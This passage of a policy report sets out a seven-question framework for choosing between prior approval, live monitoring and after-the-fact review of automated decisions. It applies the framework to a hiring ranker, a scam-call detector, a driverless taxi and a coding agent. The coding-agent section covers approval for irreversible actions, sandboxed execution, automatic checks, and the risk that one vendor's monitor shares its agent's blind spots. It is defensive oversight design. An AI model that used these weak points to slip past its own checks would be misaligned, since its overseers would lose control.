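The following sequence is this report's own synthesis, and no regulator has adopted or tested it. It begins with the questions that can rule out prior approval, to avoid spending months evaluating reviewers who could never act in time. It works best when applied to one type of action rather than a whole product, since the same coding agent can correct a typo or delete a database. Every system needs some institutional oversight, such as a published test for a minor feature or a permit for a dangerous one.

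1. Can someone undo the act? If they can do so quickly and cheaply, the system can act first and after-the-fact review is enough. If they can't, some check has to come before the act. Many cases fall in between. An agency can repay a suspended benefit but can't reverse an eviction that followed, so it should keep paying until someone has reviewed the case.
2. Is there time for a person to notice, understand and act? If there isn't, the law should rely on institutional oversight, with limits set in advance, tests before sale and a fallback that works by itself. If the harm develops slowly enough to interrupt, live monitoring may be enough. If the system can safely wait, prior approval is possible.
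3. Does the reviewer beat the break-even error rate, allowing for how serious each kind of error is? If so, prior approval makes sense. If not, the deployer should send reviewers only the doubtful cases or use an automatic check. If nobody knows, the law can require approval for a limited period while the deployer measures the reviewers with planted errors.
4. What data must the reviewer see? If the organisation already needs the data to make the decision, an employee can review it. If it would have to collect private material, it should review cases on request, use small redacted samples or rely on tests with volunteers.
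5. Does the system have a connection? If it does, live monitoring and a remote stop are possible. If it doesn't, the owner needs a stop control and a log on the device, and most of the institutional oversight has to happen before release.
6. Who bears the harm? If only the user does, and understands the risk, the user can decide how often to approve actions. If other people do, the user's consent isn't enough, so a regulator should set a minimum standard and require reports of serious incidents.
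7. Does the person affected need an appeal? If the decision concerns something important, such as a job or an income, they should get after-the-fact review by someone who can change it, whatever the other answers are. A reviewer who would add errors by checking everything can still help here, because complaints contain more mistakes and often new facts.

Some people would start instead with the rights of the person affected. Green cites the argument that individual justice requires human judgment when a decision involves ethics and context. Someone who accepts this might insist on a human decision even if it were less accurate. People will also disagree about what to do when nobody knows how good the reviewers are. Requiring human approval in the meantime is the cautious choice when suspending someone's benefits, but people could die if it delays a useful medical system.

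### Four products

| Question | Hiring ranker | On-device scam-call detector | Driverless taxi | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can someone undo the act? | Yes, until the employer fills the job | The user can ignore a warning, but often can't recover lost money | Not a collision | Most edits, but not a leak |
| Is there time for a person? | Yes, usually days | Yes, but only for the user | Not in an emergency; yes if the car is stuck | Yes, the agent can wait |
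| Does the reviewer beat the break-even rate? | Unknown, and people disagree about the right answer | Probably for false alarms, not for missed scams | Unknown | Unknown, but users add little to a good automatic check |
| What data must they see? | Applications the employer already holds | Private calls | Video of the road | Code and commands the user can already see |
| Is there a connection? | Yes | For updates, not for analysing calls | Usually, but it can fail | Usually |
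| Who bears the harm? | Applicants | The user and wrongly flagged callers | Passengers and other road users | The user, the employer and sometimes customers |
| Does anyone need an appeal? | Yes | Not against a warning | No, but victims need an investigation and compensation | Not usually |
| Oversight that follows | Human review of selected applicants, audits by group, appeals | User control, independent tests, voluntary reports | A permit, remote help, power to suspend the service | Automatic checks, with approval for plans and irreversible actions |

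An employer using the hiring ranker would need about 83 hours to read 500 applications at ten minutes each. A manager could instead read the 60 applications closest to the cut-off, before seeing their scores, and 40 chosen at random from those ranked lower. This would take about 17 hours, and the random 40 would help show whether the software is rejecting good applicants. An outside auditor should compare the results for different groups, and rejected applicants should be able to appeal before the employer fills the job.

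Someone who thinks every applicant deserves a human reader would require all 83 hours, while someone more worried about recruiters' own prejudices might prefer a ranker that had passed a strict audit. The European experiment on hiring and lending gives some support to the second view, since many of the professionals favoured applicants from their own country.

The scam-call detector needs much less oversight because it only warns the user. An independent laboratory can test it with staged calls, and the user can switch it off. If an update let the phone block calls by itself, the provider would need stronger evidence about false alarms, and a charity whose calls never got through would need a way to complain.

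Whether the feature should be on by default is a harder choice. Many people at risk of fraud will never find the setting, which is a good argument for switching it on. People who share Whittaker's fear that phones will later scan for other things would leave it off, at least until the law bans any other use of the results.

A driverless taxi can't wait for a person in an emergency, so most of the oversight has to come earlier, through tests and a permit for a limited area. Remote assistants can help a car that has already stopped safely. The regulator should also be able to suspend the service before anyone has died. For the regulator to be 95% confident that a fleet kills people less often than once per 100 million miles, which is close to the US average, the fleet would have to drive about 300 million miles without a death.

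How safe the taxi must be is partly a moral question. One regulator might allow it as soon as it appears to injure fewer people than average drivers do, because people would also die during a delay. Another might compare it with a sober, attentive driver, since pedestrians never agreed to take the risk. Before requiring a permanent safety operator, either regulator should want a trial showing that operators prevent crashes.

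A coding agent can wait for approval, but it asks so often that users stop reading the requests. CCIA warns that repeated consent requests from consumer agents also reduce the value of human involvement where it matters. If only three of an agent's 200 actions are irreversible, it should ask about those three and do the rest in a restricted environment with backups. The user can also approve the plan at the start and leave individual commands to an automatic check.

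A company that sells both the agent and the automatic check has a reason to overstate how well the check works, and two AI systems from one company may miss the same attack. A cautious employer might buy the check from another supplier or keep human approval for all changes to live systems. A hobbyist who has a backup could reasonably skip approval altogether, as long as the agent can't reach anyone else's data.
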